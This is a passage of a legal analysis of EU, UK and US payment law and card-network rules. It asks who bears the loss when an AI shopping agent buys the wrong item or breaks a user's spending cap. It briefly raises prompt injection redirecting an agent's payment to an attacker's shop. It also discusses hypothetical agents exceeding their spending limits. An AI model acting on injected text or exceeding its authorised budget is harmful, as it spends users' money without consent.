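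This result is awkward for users, who have a fairly good claim over a €420 ticket they can use but a weak one over an unusable €390 ticket for the wrong week. If the agent had booked the right week for €390 but chosen a 5 a.m. departure, the payment would be authorised, because the agent would only have misjudged what the user wanted.

### Spending limits at the bank

A spending limit works better if the bank enforces it. PSD2 allows banks and customers to agree on limits, but Article 51 of the new Regulation requires banks to offer them. The user can set a limit per transaction or per period, and the bank must not execute a payment that exceeds it. With a limit of €400 per transaction, the bank would reject the €420 payment, so the user would have nothing to dispute.

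A user who raises the limit remotely must authenticate, and the increase takes effect after four hours unless the user has shortened or switched off the delay. An agent that finds a more expensive fare therefore can't raise the limit on its own.

Article 51 lets users set different limits for different payment instruments, but it may not entitle them to a separate limit for the agent, because under Recital 24 a token that stands in for a card is not a payment instrument. A user who wants to restrict only the agent may therefore need to give it a separate card or rely on a limit that the wallet offers voluntarily.

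TrueLayer's *Payment choice, not cards by default* describes a bank-payment product with more detailed controls. The user's bank limits the size of each payment, total spending over a period and how long the permission lasts, and it rejects any payment outside those limits. TrueLayer sells this product, but such limits are still better than a cap set in a chat. They would not, however, block the €390 ticket for the wrong week.

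### Refunds when the amount was left open

Article 76 of PSD2 gives the payer a refund for some authorised payments whose amount was not fixed in advance. Regulation 79 does the same in the UK, and Article 62 of the new EU Regulation keeps the right. The payment must have been initiated by or through the seller, and two conditions apply:

1. The authorisation did not specify the exact amount.
2. The amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending, the contract with the bank and the circumstances.

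The payer must claim within eight weeks of the debit and, if the bank asks, prove that both conditions are met. Eight weeks is much shorter than the 13 months allowed for reporting an unauthorised payment, so a user who checks statements only every few months could lose this right. Once the payer claims, the bank has 10 business days, or 15 under the new Regulation, to refund the full amount or justify a refusal.

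This refund was originally used for charges such as car hire and hotel bills, but it also suits agent purchases. Recital 90 of the new Regulation counts card payments among those initiated by or through the seller, so a card purchase can qualify even if the authentication rules don't treat it as seller-initiated. Suppose a user who usually pays about €150 for a flight asks for "a reasonably priced flight", and the agent spends €1,100. The user never approved an exact amount and has a good argument that €1,100 was unexpected.

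The user has two alternative claims over the €420 ticket. If the cap limited the consent, the payment was unauthorised. If the bank argues that the user authorised it through a general instruction, the user can reply that the instruction named no exact amount and that a €400 cap made €420 unexpected. The bank's best response is that the agent accepted an exact fare of €420 on the user's behalf, but this assumes the agent had authority to accept it, which is the point in dispute.

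The €390 ticket doesn't qualify, because the user expected to pay up to €400 and the refund doesn't depend on dates. Even the €1,100 fare falls outside this rule if the agent starts an ordinary bank transfer for the user, because that payment isn't initiated by or through the seller. A bank can also exclude the refund right by contract in some cases where the payer gave consent directly to the bank.

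### Is the agent a third party acting without consent?

Under Article 49(1a) of the new Regulation, a payment is not authorised if a third party "acting without the consent of the payment service user" initiated or modified it. PSD2 doesn't spell out this rule. Software is not a legal person, so in a case involving an AI agent, the third party would have to be the agent provider.

The wording helps the user because it mentions stolen credentials only as an example, so it isn't limited to thieves. It could cover the agent provider, a separate company whose system started the €420 payment when the user had not agreed to a payment of that size. This reading would also defeat the bank's argument that the agent used the card in the agreed form, because a thief with the right credentials does that too.

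The rule's purpose supports the opposite conclusion. The Council of the European Union's text illustrates the rule with fraudulently obtained credentials, whereas here the user chose the agent and gave it permission to pay. If a provider counted as an outsider whenever its agent departed from an instruction, banks would have to cover users' losses from mistakes by companies the banks had not chosen. The user could also struggle to sustain the argument, since a person can hardly rely on an agent to make purchases and then disown it whenever a purchase disappoints.

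A sensible reading would treat the two tickets differently. The provider had no consent to start the €420 payment. The ordinary rule on consent already allows that conclusion, and Article 49(1a) supports it. The provider did have permission to spend the €390, but spent it badly. Treating it as if it had no permission would stretch the rule much further.

Prompt injection is a closer fit, because an attacker who plants text that makes the agent send €390 to a different shop has arguably initiated or modified the payment without consent, even though the amount is within the budget. The bank might reply that the attacker only influenced the agent's choice and did not initiate or modify the payment itself, a distinction the Regulation doesn't address.

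### When the agent provider needs a payment licence

Grabowski and Costea set out three regulatory models for agent payments under EU law:

| Model | Main feature | Regulatory position |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol only | The agent relies on a payment protocol, with no licensed firm in a separate role | May need a licence if it starts payments from a payment account |
| Licensed provider | A payment service provider licensed under PSD2 takes part | The licensed firm must follow PSD2 |
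| Contract-based | One company provides the agent and another provides the payment credentials | The credentials company can often count as a technical provider, but outsourcing rules may apply |

The protocol-only model has been compared to screen scraping, in which software accesses a customer's online bank account through the same interface the customer uses. The law firm Ashurst expects agents to move into bank-to-bank payments and asks whether their providers would need authorisation as payment initiation service providers. Under the ordinary definition, a provider would need it if it starts payments at the user's request from an account held at another firm.

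An agent provider that only finds goods and passes a card token to the seller usually needs no payment licence. Recital 24 of the new Regulation treats a wallet as a technical service if it never holds the user's money and works under contracts with the user's bank or card issuer. A provider that asks users to load €400 into a wallet before the agent shops may need a licence, because issuing that kind of wallet is a payment service.

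Commercial agents may be an exception. Recital 11 excludes payments through an agent with an agreement to negotiate or conclude purchases for the buyer alone, even if the agent holds the buyer's money. An AI agent provider might try to use this exclusion, but would struggle to do so if it also acted for sellers. The European Banking Authority is due to issue guidelines on what the exclusion covers.

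A provider that remains a technical service has little liability under payment law. Article 58 of the new Regulation covers failures to support strong customer authentication, but it protects only sellers and payment firms within their contractual relationship with the provider, so the user has no claim under it.

A licence changes who ultimately pays. Suppose a licensed agent provider starts a €420 bank transfer despite the €400 cap, and the bank, under an exemption, doesn't ask the user to authenticate. The user claims the refund from the bank. The provider must then prove that the payment was authorised within its own part of the process, and if it is liable, it must reimburse the bank. The provider also holds the record of the user's instruction, which would show that the agent had permission to spend less than €400.

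## How does United States payment law treat the same mistake?

In the United States, too, a bank normally owes no refund for a purchase that the user approved on a screen that described it accurately. But a user whose agent breaks a spending limit is probably worse off than one in Europe. Under US debit card rules, someone who lends a card to a person who overspends can bear the whole loss, and banks can argue that using an agent amounts to lending the card.

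The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cover credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for both regulations.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised only if it meets three conditions:

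1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

The definition excludes some transfers that would otherwise qualify. The most important exclusion here is for transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. The others cover fraud by the consumer and transfers initiated by the financial institution or its employee.

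Suppose the wrong-week ticket costs $420 and the user approves the purchase with a debit card. If the user's tap started the transfer, the user initiated it, so the claim fails the first condition. If the agent started the transfer after the tap, it had actual authority to make that payment, so the claim fails the second. A useless ticket may give the user no benefit, but that satisfies only the third condition. The claim for the coffee machine fails in the same way.

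### When someone lends a card

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the official commentary on Regulation E, covers a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker who then exceeds the authority given. The consumer is "fully liable" unless they have told the bank that the other person's transfers are no longer authorised. If a user lends a brother a debit card for a purchase of up to $400 and he spends $420, the user is liable for all $420.

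*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, describes an "access device" trap. A user who gives an agent card details, or an API key that lets software reach an account, may have furnished an access device. If so, the usual limits on the user's liability do not apply when the agent exceeds its authority.

Lawyers disagree about how firmly the rule applies to agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, describes the question between user and bank as "largely settled" against the user. In Goodwin's view, users who let another party, human or AI, pay with their credentials must bear the consequences unless the bank has been told that access is revoked or it breaks its own security procedures.

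Lande (2026) treats the question as open in *New Reg E Liability*, asking whether a debit card has been stolen when an agent uses it to buy 260 chicken nuggets. Lande also warns banks that they may bear the risk of such errors. The Consumer Bankers Association likewise describes the rule's application to agents as unclear. The law does not seem largely settled, because the exclusion requires that the consumer furnished the device to a "person", and an agent may not be one.

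### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, such as a corporation or a partnership. Software is neither, so a user could argue that giving a card to an agent is not furnishing it to a person and that the exclusion therefore doesn't apply.

However, a transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is just software and no other person is involved, a court would probably find that the user initiated the payment with a tool. The transfer would then not count as unauthorised, even though the exclusion would not apply.

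The bank can instead argue that the user furnished the card to the agent provider, which is normally a corporation and therefore a person, and that the provider's system exceeded its authority. This is probably the best reading when the user has typed a debit-card number into an account with the provider.

This argument is less convincing when the provider never receives the card details, as in ChatGPT Wallet. If a similar wallet allowed standing instructions, the user could argue that the card network supplied the means of payment by issuing the token. The bank would reply that the user set up the wallet and that the definition of an access device is broad enough to include a token.

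Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has a weaker claim, because there may be no outside company that could have initiated the payment.

Lande also raises the possibility that the user was fraudulently induced to give the agent card details. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* confirm that a consumer tricked into sharing account information has not furnished an access device. This would protect someone who downloads a fake shopping agent that steals card numbers. It would not protect someone whose genuine agent makes a mistake, unless the provider deceived the user about what the agent would do.

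The CFPB also treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses a mobile wallet to pay. A user could compare this to a prompt injection that makes an agent buy from an attacker's shop. The bank could answer that the attacker never gained control of the wallet and that the user's own agent made the payment.

All of these are interpretations of the law, not rulings. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

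### Does revoking access restore protection?

A user can end the exclusion for furnished devices, but only for later payments and only by telling the bank. Disconnecting the agent in the provider's app is not enough under the wording of Regulation E, which requires notice to the financial institution. If the user calls the bank on Friday to withdraw the agent's authority and the agent spends $420 on Sunday, the exclusion no longer applies. The Sunday payment must still meet the three conditions in the definition of an unauthorized transfer, so a user who keeps the goods may not get the money back.

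The notice must also be about transfers by "that person". If the agent and the user share a card number, the bank may be unable to tell their payments apart, so asking for a replacement card is safer. It is less certain that a notice limiting the agent to $400 would qualify. The user could call it a partial revocation, but the regulation refers to transfers that are "no longer authorized", and a limit leaves most of them authorized.

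Regulation E gives consumers a separate right to stop transfers that they authorised in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. The consumer must tell the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. A fixed weekly grocery payment might qualify, but an order that an agent places whenever a price falls would not.

### How much can the user lose?

If a thief uses a lost or stolen debit card, the user's share depends on how quickly they report it. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a user who notifies the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft bears at most $50. After that the maximum is $500, calculated as follows:

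user's share = the lesser of $500 and (the lesser of $50 and A, plus B)

A is the amount taken before the two business days end, and B is the amount taken after that but before the user notifies the bank. B counts only if the bank shows that a report within the two days would have prevented those transfers.

A user who discovers a theft on Monday and reports it on Friday bears $50 if the thief spent $420 on Tuesday, but could bear all $420 if the thief spent it on Thursday. A user who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement faces unlimited liability for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

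An agent's mistake doesn't fit this scale well, because nobody lost or stole the card. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) reproduces a summary from federal examination procedures. It says that consumers are not liable for unauthorised transfers that don't involve a lost or stolen device, if they report them within the 60 days. A dispute over an agent that broke its limit is therefore close to all or nothing. The user would recover the full $420 if the payment was unauthorised and nothing if it was authorised.

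A user's carelessness matters less in the United States than in Europe. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even a consumer who writes the PIN on the card keeps the normal limits on liability. A bank can't increase a user's liability because they approved an agent's requests carelessly, but it can still argue that the user authorized the payment.

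### What the bank must do when the user complains

Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, describes the steps a bank must follow:

1. The user reports the error, by phone or in writing, within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows it.
2. The bank starts investigating promptly. It can't first require the user to contact the seller or file a police report.
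3. The bank normally has 10 business days to finish. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for point-of-sale debit-card payments, if it provisionally credits the account.
4. If it finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. If it finds none, it explains why in writing and can take back the provisional credit.

A user who claims that an agent spent $420 without authority might get the money back within about two weeks, at least temporarily. The bank can withhold up to $50 of this provisional credit in some circumstances.

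If a user claims that a transfer was unauthorised, the bank has the burden of proving that the user authorised it. The bank must review the relevant information in its own records, but it may see only what the agent spent, not what the user authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference.

The procedure also covers "incorrect" transfers, which may include a $490 debit when the user approved $420, or two debits for one order. This category probably doesn't cover the wrong-week ticket, because the correct amount went to the correct airline.

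An agent provider may have its own duties under Regulation E. Even a non-bank counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. The CFPB gives the example of a payment company whose mobile wallet can start debit-card payments. An agent provider with a similar wallet might therefore have to investigate errors. However, a purchase that was accurately displayed and approved by the user would still not be an unauthorised transfer.

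### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to the lesser of $50 and the amount charged before the cardholder notifies the issuer. As with debit cards, the issuer must prove that the use was authorised. Under the official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing for an unauthorised online order made with only the card number, because nothing identified the person placing the order.

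A charge counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what reasonably goes with that permission, such as paying a normal delivery charge. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card, regardless of the cardholder's private instructions.

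In the flight and appliance cases, the user actually authorised the $420 charge. Apparent authority matters when the agent breaks a limit, such as "under $400". The seller receives valid card credentials that the user chose to make available to the agent, and typically cannot know about the limit. Goodwin concludes that apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority, while the Consumer Bankers Association considers the question unclear "at best".

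An older case about a human borrower supports Goodwin. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The cardholder had also asked American Express in writing not to let the total exceed $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that the $50 cap did not apply because the cardholder had voluntarily let him use the card. The decision doesn't bind federal courts or other states, but issuers could cite it against a user whose agent broke a spending limit.

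In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that a cardholder who fails to examine statements that would reveal fraud can create apparent authority for later charges. An assistant at a New York property firm had fraudulently obtained cards in her own name on accounts belonging to the firm and its owner, and charged roughly $300,000 in 1992 and 1993. The court held that her fraud did not in itself give her apparent authority, so the cap protected the cardholders against the early charges. It sent the case back to determine when a reasonable cardholder would have checked the first statement.

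*Minskoff* gives agent users a reason to read their first statement. Suppose an agent repeatedly exceeds a weekly grocery limit and the user ignores the statements for six months. Even if the first few charges lacked apparent authority, an issuer could use *Minskoff* to argue that the later ones had it. The comparison isn't exact, because the assistant in *Minskoff* was a thief who had no permission to use the cards, whereas the user chose the agent.

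Regulation Z raises the same difficulty as Regulation E because it also defines unauthorised use as use by a "person" other than the cardholder. If the agent is only a tool, the issuer can argue that the cardholder used the card.

### Billing errors and claims against the issuer

Regulation Z also lets credit-card users dispute some charges whether or not they authorised them. Under section 1026.13, a billing error includes a charge for goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The consumer must send written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute. The consumer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

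"As agreed" refers to the agreement with the seller, and in the appliance case the seller shipped the model in the order. The user's different request to the agent was not part of that agreement. If the seller had shipped another model, or two machines instead of one, that would be a billing error.

The user probably cannot get round this by refusing delivery, even though they would then not have accepted the machine. The official commentary gives the example of a consumer who refuses goods because they do not comply with the contract, and this machine does comply. Goodwin expects some users to present ordinary regret as a failure of acceptance or delivery, and notes that the seller usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds.

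Section 1026.12(c) also lets a cardholder raise claims against the issuer that they have against the seller, apart from tort claims. The conditions are fairly strict:

- The cardholder has made a good-faith attempt to resolve the dispute with the seller.
- The purchase cost more than $50.
- It took place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address.
- The cardholder still owes the issuer money for it.

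State law determines where an online purchase takes place, so the third condition can cause a dispute. These rules don't help the user with the original $420 ticket, because the airline sold the flight shown on the screen and the user has no claim against it. If the airline had falsely described the fare as refundable, the user might have a contract claim and could withhold the unpaid balance.

### The two purchases in dollars

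The table compares exact approval with a standing instruction to spend less than $400. In the second pair of cases, the agent buys the right flight or machine but pays $420 without showing the user the price.

| Purchase | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-week ticket, exact approval | User bears $420 | User bears $420 |
| Wrong coffee machine, exact approval | User bears $420 unless the seller accepts a return | User bears $420 unless the seller accepts a return |
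| Right ticket, limit breached | User probably bears $420 | User probably bears $420 |
| Right coffee machine, limit breached | User probably bears $420; refund possible if the card was not "furnished" and the user received no benefit | User probably bears $420; loss capped at $50 if there was no apparent authority and the user received no benefit |

The card networks' zero-liability policies can reduce the $50 to nothing, but they too apply to unauthorised payments.

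The condition about benefit makes the right ticket a poor basis for a claim. The user can take the flight, even if it cost $20 more than they wanted to spend. A user who returns the coffee machine unopened has a better argument that they received no benefit. American courts have sometimes found a benefit in quite small sums: in *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), which the Consumer Bankers Association cites, a cardholder who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account could not claim unauthorised use. (The association's own summary of Regulation E gets this point backwards, by suggesting that a benefit to the consumer restores their protection.)

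A user whose agent books a $390 ticket for the wrong week plainly receives no benefit and can argue that the agent had no authority to book that week. In Europe, this claim is weaker than one over a usable ticket that exceeded the limit. On the benefit condition alone, American law favours the user with the useless ticket, although the rule on furnished cards could still defeat the claim.

### Business payments

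Regulation E covers only accounts established primarily for personal, family or household purposes. Business wire transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in substantially the same form. Article 4A also covers certain instant payments, according to the *Agentic Payments Playbook*, a guide for developers by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

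Under Article 4A, a business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code and a second approval. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody there authorised it. The business can avoid liability if it proves that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who gained access through a source it controlled. A company that gave its agent the payment credentials would struggle to prove either point.

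Separate rules can protect a business if the agreed procedure is designed to detect errors and would have caught a wrong payee, an excessive amount or a duplicate. They do not cover a correct payment for the wrong goods.

### What banks and regulators have said

Some banks are already trying to settle the question through their own policies. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported on November 24 that the bank was telling customers they were responsible for what their agents do with their money. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep agents out of customer accounts and that lawyers expect litigation.

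A bank's terms can't take away rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The CFPB states that an agreement restricting those rights violates the Act. If the furnished-card rule covers agents, Wells Fargo's position largely repeats the law, but if it doesn't, the bank can't create the same liability by contract. Such a term also couldn't make the customer pay when a thief steals the card details from the agent provider.

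PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair to customers. Their review could change what banks tell customers without settling what "furnished" means.

The Federal Trade Commission oversees most non-bank companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said businesses that use AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). His statement could matter to an agent provider that misleads its users, but it doesn't require a bank to refund a mistaken purchase. Benton, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, does not mention AI agents in either of his guides to Regulation E.

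The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January 2026 that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and had not indicated that they would do so soon. Its paper grew out of a two-day meeting in late 2025 with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. It identifies several legal gaps besides the one in Regulation E:

- Human agents owe duties of loyalty and care, but it is unclear whether software does, so an agent might be free to favour sellers that pay its provider.
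- Examiners regularly inspect banks, whereas authorities usually act against AI developers only after harm has occurred.
- Many laws require companies to give disclosures to the consumer, without addressing whether giving them to the consumer's agent is enough.
- An agent might pay in cryptocurrency, where it is uncertain whether Regulation E applies.

The association represents banks, so it can be expected to emphasise gaps in the supervision of technology companies. But its warning about furnished cards goes against its members' immediate interest, because banks benefit if customers bear the cost of their agents' mistakes. The paper defines agent payments narrowly, as payments in which the consumer takes no part at the moment of authorisation, so the uncertainty it describes mainly concerns standing instructions. That uncertainty does little to help a user who saw the wrong week on the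 screen and approved the ticket anyway.

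## When can a card payment be reversed, and who then pays?

An issuer can sometimes reverse a card payment that the user authorised, for example because the goods never arrived. These reversals, called chargebacks, cover some losses that payment law leaves with the user. They normally don't cover the flight or appliance case, because both sellers supplied what the order described. American Express has promised separate protection against agent errors, but its outline terms don't make clear whether this covers purchases that the user approved.

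### From complaint to ruling

Only an issuer can start a chargeback, according to Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023). Suppose a user pays €420 by Mastercard for a coffee machine and it never arrives:

1. The user complains to the issuer, which checks that the complaint meets the conditions for a chargeback, is in time and has the required evidence.
2. The issuer charges the payment back. Mastercard credits the issuer with €420 and debits the acquirer, which usually takes the money from the seller.
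3. The seller can accept the loss or contest it. If it has proof of delivery, the acquirer sends that to the issuer and Mastercard moves the €420 back.
4. The issuer can give up or press on, in some cases through a further exchange called pre-arbitration. An acquirer that ignores this stage for 30 days bears the loss.
5. If the two still disagree, the issuer can ask for arbitration. Mastercard decides who bears the €420 and may add fees. The losing firm has 45 days to appeal, again to Mastercard.

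A Mastercard dispute can take 130 days to reach arbitration if everyone uses the full time allowed. According to Elavon, an acquirer, its side has 45 days to rebut the dispute. The issuer then has 45 days to open pre-arbitration, Elavon has 30 days to respond, and the issuer has 10 days to escalate.

Visa handles fraud disputes through a process called Allocation, and complaints about goods and processing errors through one called Collaboration, according to Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2026). In Allocation, Visa uses its own transaction data to assign the loss at the start, and the acquirer has to challenge the result. In Collaboration, the two sides exchange evidence first.

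According to Chargeflow, a cardholder usually has 120 days to complain, and Visa charges $600 for an arbitration ruling. The fee is more than the ticket or the coffee machine cost, so a firm with a good case may still prefer to give up.

### Network rules and legal rights

Chargeback rules bind firms by contract. Visa says its rules govern the participation of its financial institution clients, and it refers cardholders to their issuer for questions about a transaction. A seller's agreement with its acquirer binds the seller to the rules. The cardholder has no contract with Visa and ordinarily can't sue to enforce its rules.

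An issuer must give a cardholder any refund the law requires, even if it can't recover the money through a chargeback. Suppose a user in the EU notices an unauthorised payment ten months after the debit and reports it at once. The user is within the 13-month legal limit, so the issuer must refund the payment. But the issuer has probably missed the card network's chargeback deadline, in which case it bears the loss itself.

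If a customer authorises a payment for a machine that turns out to be broken, EU payment law doesn't require the bank to refund it, but the bank can usually reverse the payment through a chargeback. In the UK, a customer has no legal right to a chargeback, but the Financial Ombudsman Service generally expects a bank to attempt one that has a reasonable prospect of success.

Card rules and the law match closely in one situation. Mastercard lists a chargeback for an "unreasonable amount", available only in the European Economic Area, Gibraltar and the UK. It appears to correspond to the legal refund for payments whose amount the user left open. An issuer that refunded an unexpectedly expensive flight under that law might therefore recover the money from the airline, even though the airline sold the ticket at its advertised price.

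A user whose agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, may have none of these options. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites directly. These payments settle instantly, and neither the consumer nor a bank has a right to reverse them.

### Which disputes qualify

Mastercard groups chargebacks into fraud, problems with the issuer's acceptance of the charge, processing errors and cardholder disputes. Visa's numbered conditions, which the acquirer Valitor lists, follow nearly the same division. These are the ones most likely to matter for an agent purchase:

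| What went wrong | Visa condition | Mastercard reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder ordered the machine online | 10.4, other fraud | No cardholder authorisation |
| The seller charged €490 for a €420 order | 12.5, incorrect amount | Transaction amount differs |
| The seller charged one order twice | 12.6, duplicate processing | Duplicate transaction |
| The machine never arrived | 13.1, not received | Goods not provided |
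| The seller sent a different model from the one ordered | 13.3, not as described | Goods not as described |
| The user returned the machine but got no credit | 13.7, cancelled | Credit not processed |
| The agent chose the wrong flight or machine and the user approved it | None | None |

In the appliance case, the shop sent the model named in the order, so a "not as described" dispute fails, as does a billing-error claim under Regulation Z.

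A fraud claim under condition 10.4 would not help a user who tapped to approve the purchase. The cardholder has to deny having authorised or taken part in it, which this user can't truthfully do, and the airline could respond with the record of the approval.

Returning the coffee machine may create a new claim. Visa's *Cancelled Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.7* covers sellers that take goods back without issuing a credit, and sellers that refuse returns but did not properly disclose that policy. If the shop accepts the machine and keeps the €420, the issuer can charge the payment back, whatever the reason for the return.

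The same condition gives the user in the flight case a limited way to dispute the charge. The approval screen showed the right dates for the ticket, but suppose it left out the word "non-refundable". The user could cancel the ticket and argue that the airline never disclosed its cancellation policy. The airline would reply that its server sent the policy to the agent. It is hard to predict whose argument would win, because the agent provider controls the approval screen, whereas a seller on an ordinary website controls the page that shows its terms.

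Duplicate orders can also be harder to dispute than they seem. Condition 12.6 suits cases where a seller processes one order twice, but an agent that loses a confirmation and tries again places two orders. If the seller has shipped two machines, it can show that the charges were separate. The user would do better to refuse or return the second machine.

The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, says that card disputes have traditionally involved criminal fraud, merchant error or buyer's remorse, and that agent purchases add a fourth category. To the seller, though, an agent's misreading looks like buyer's remorse, because the order is valid, the goods match it, and the customer no longer wants them.

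The rules are least settled for standing instructions. If an issuer has to refund a payment that exceeded the user's spending cap, it would probably have to use a fraud category to recover the money, even though nobody committed fraud and the agent presented valid credentials. FBT Gibbons advises banks to decide in advance whether to treat complaints about such payments as unauthorised transfers, billing disputes or chargebacks, because the customer's rights and the bank's losses depend on which they choose.

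### What 3-D Secure changes

3-D Secure is the card industry's system for authenticating cardholders online, and issuers in Europe commonly use it for strong customer authentication. Before payment, the seller's system sends the issuer data about the purchase and the device, with up to 150 data elements according to FBT Gibbons. The issuer either accepts the cardholder based on that data or asks for a further check, such as a fingerprint or a one-time code. The payment request then includes the result.

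Successful authentication normally moves the cost of fraud from the seller to the issuer, which is known as the liability shift. If a thief spends €420 with stolen card details and the seller did not use 3-D Secure, the issuer refunds the cardholder and charges the payment back, so the seller loses €420. If the issuer authenticated the thief through 3-D Secure, it must still refund the cardholder where the law requires, but it normally can't charge the payment back as fraud.

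Under the networks' rules, the loss often shifts to the issuer when the seller attempted authentication, even if the issuer did not take part. A seller that uses an exemption to skip authentication normally keeps the fraud risk.

The liability shift determines who pays when an impostor uses the card, so it doesn't apply to the flight or appliance case, where there was no impostor. It also doesn't affect disputes about goods. A shop that sends a broken coffee machine can lose a chargeback, and one that sends the right machine has a good defence, whether or not the buyer passed the checks.

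3-D Secure doesn't work well with agents. FBT Gibbons explains that the issuer's system may detect a data-centre address and no typing or screen activity, and so require a further check that the agent can't complete. A user who is approving the exact payment is there to complete it, but one who gave a standing instruction may not be available.

A workaround lets a seller or payment platform request authentication while the cardholder is away, but it requires a link to an earlier authenticated payment or permission. If an agent finds a coffee machine at a shop the user has never visited, there is no earlier payment to link to. Unless the network offers another form of authentication, the seller could bear the fraud risk on these purchases, which agents are meant to make easier.

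Visa's evidence rules let a seller defeat some fraud claims by pointing to earlier, undisputed purchases from the same device or internet address. But if the agent shops from its provider's data centre, a matching address may identify the provider rather than the customer.

### What Visa and Mastercard have changed

Visa and Mastercard have focused on identifying agents and controlling their access to cards. In October 2025, Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps sellers tell verified agents from malicious bots (Visa, 2025). *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that on 18 April 2026 Visa released a framework for automated purchases that follow criteria set in advance.

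Visa's public rulebook now mentions agent transactions. FBT Gibbons reports that these must use the token issued for the purpose and identity verification that meets the specifications of Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for agent payments. Visa requires the business behind the agent to have its own identifier for requesting tokens, and the consumer needs a passkey, a login credential bound to their device. In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a registry of agents and a scoring service for them.

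Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, registers and verifies each agent before allowing it onto the network, then gives it "agentic tokens" that make its transactions traceable, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. The agent can enter the token and a changing security code in the ordinary card fields of a checkout page, so the seller doesn't need to write new software.

Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* says that agents act within permissions and limits, and it promises "dispute support". In Agent Pay for Machines, a separate Mastercard product for organisations, software enforces the spending limits. But as of April 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Banks handling a dispute over an agent's Mastercard payment therefore have to apply rules written for other kinds of purchase.

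These changes should prevent some losses, because a network can reject a charge that breaks a limit and an issuer can distinguish the agent's token from the user's own card.

But a registered agent can still confuse two model numbers, and the payment would go through because its token would identify the agent correctly. Neither registration nor a token gives the issuer a new ground for charging back the coffee machine, and "dispute support" is not a promise to refund it.

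Some issuers are pushing customers towards the new tokens. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November that the bank was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them. If a payment is blocked, the user can't lose €420 through it, but they may miss the cheap fare.

### American Express's protection for agent errors

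American Express runs its own network and issues many of the cards on it, so it can decide to reimburse a customer without first persuading a separate issuer to offer the same protection. In April 2026, it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it called an industry first, along with a kit for developers who want their agents to pay with Amex.

The idea depends on "purchase intent", a record of what the customer wants the agent to buy. The customer authenticates this record and the agent sends it to American Express, which can later compare it with the purchase. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the protection in outline:

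- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express National Bank or American Express Travel Related Services Company.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- American Express must have received the authenticated purchase intent from the agent.
- An eligible error includes any purchase that deviates from that intent.
- The customer must first start a return with the seller, where a return is possible.
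- American Express covers the full transaction amount and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

The card requirement excludes European cards, and it appears to exclude Amex-branded cards issued by other banks. The agent requirement excludes a user who types an Amex number into an unregistered agent, even if that agent makes the same mistake as a registered one.

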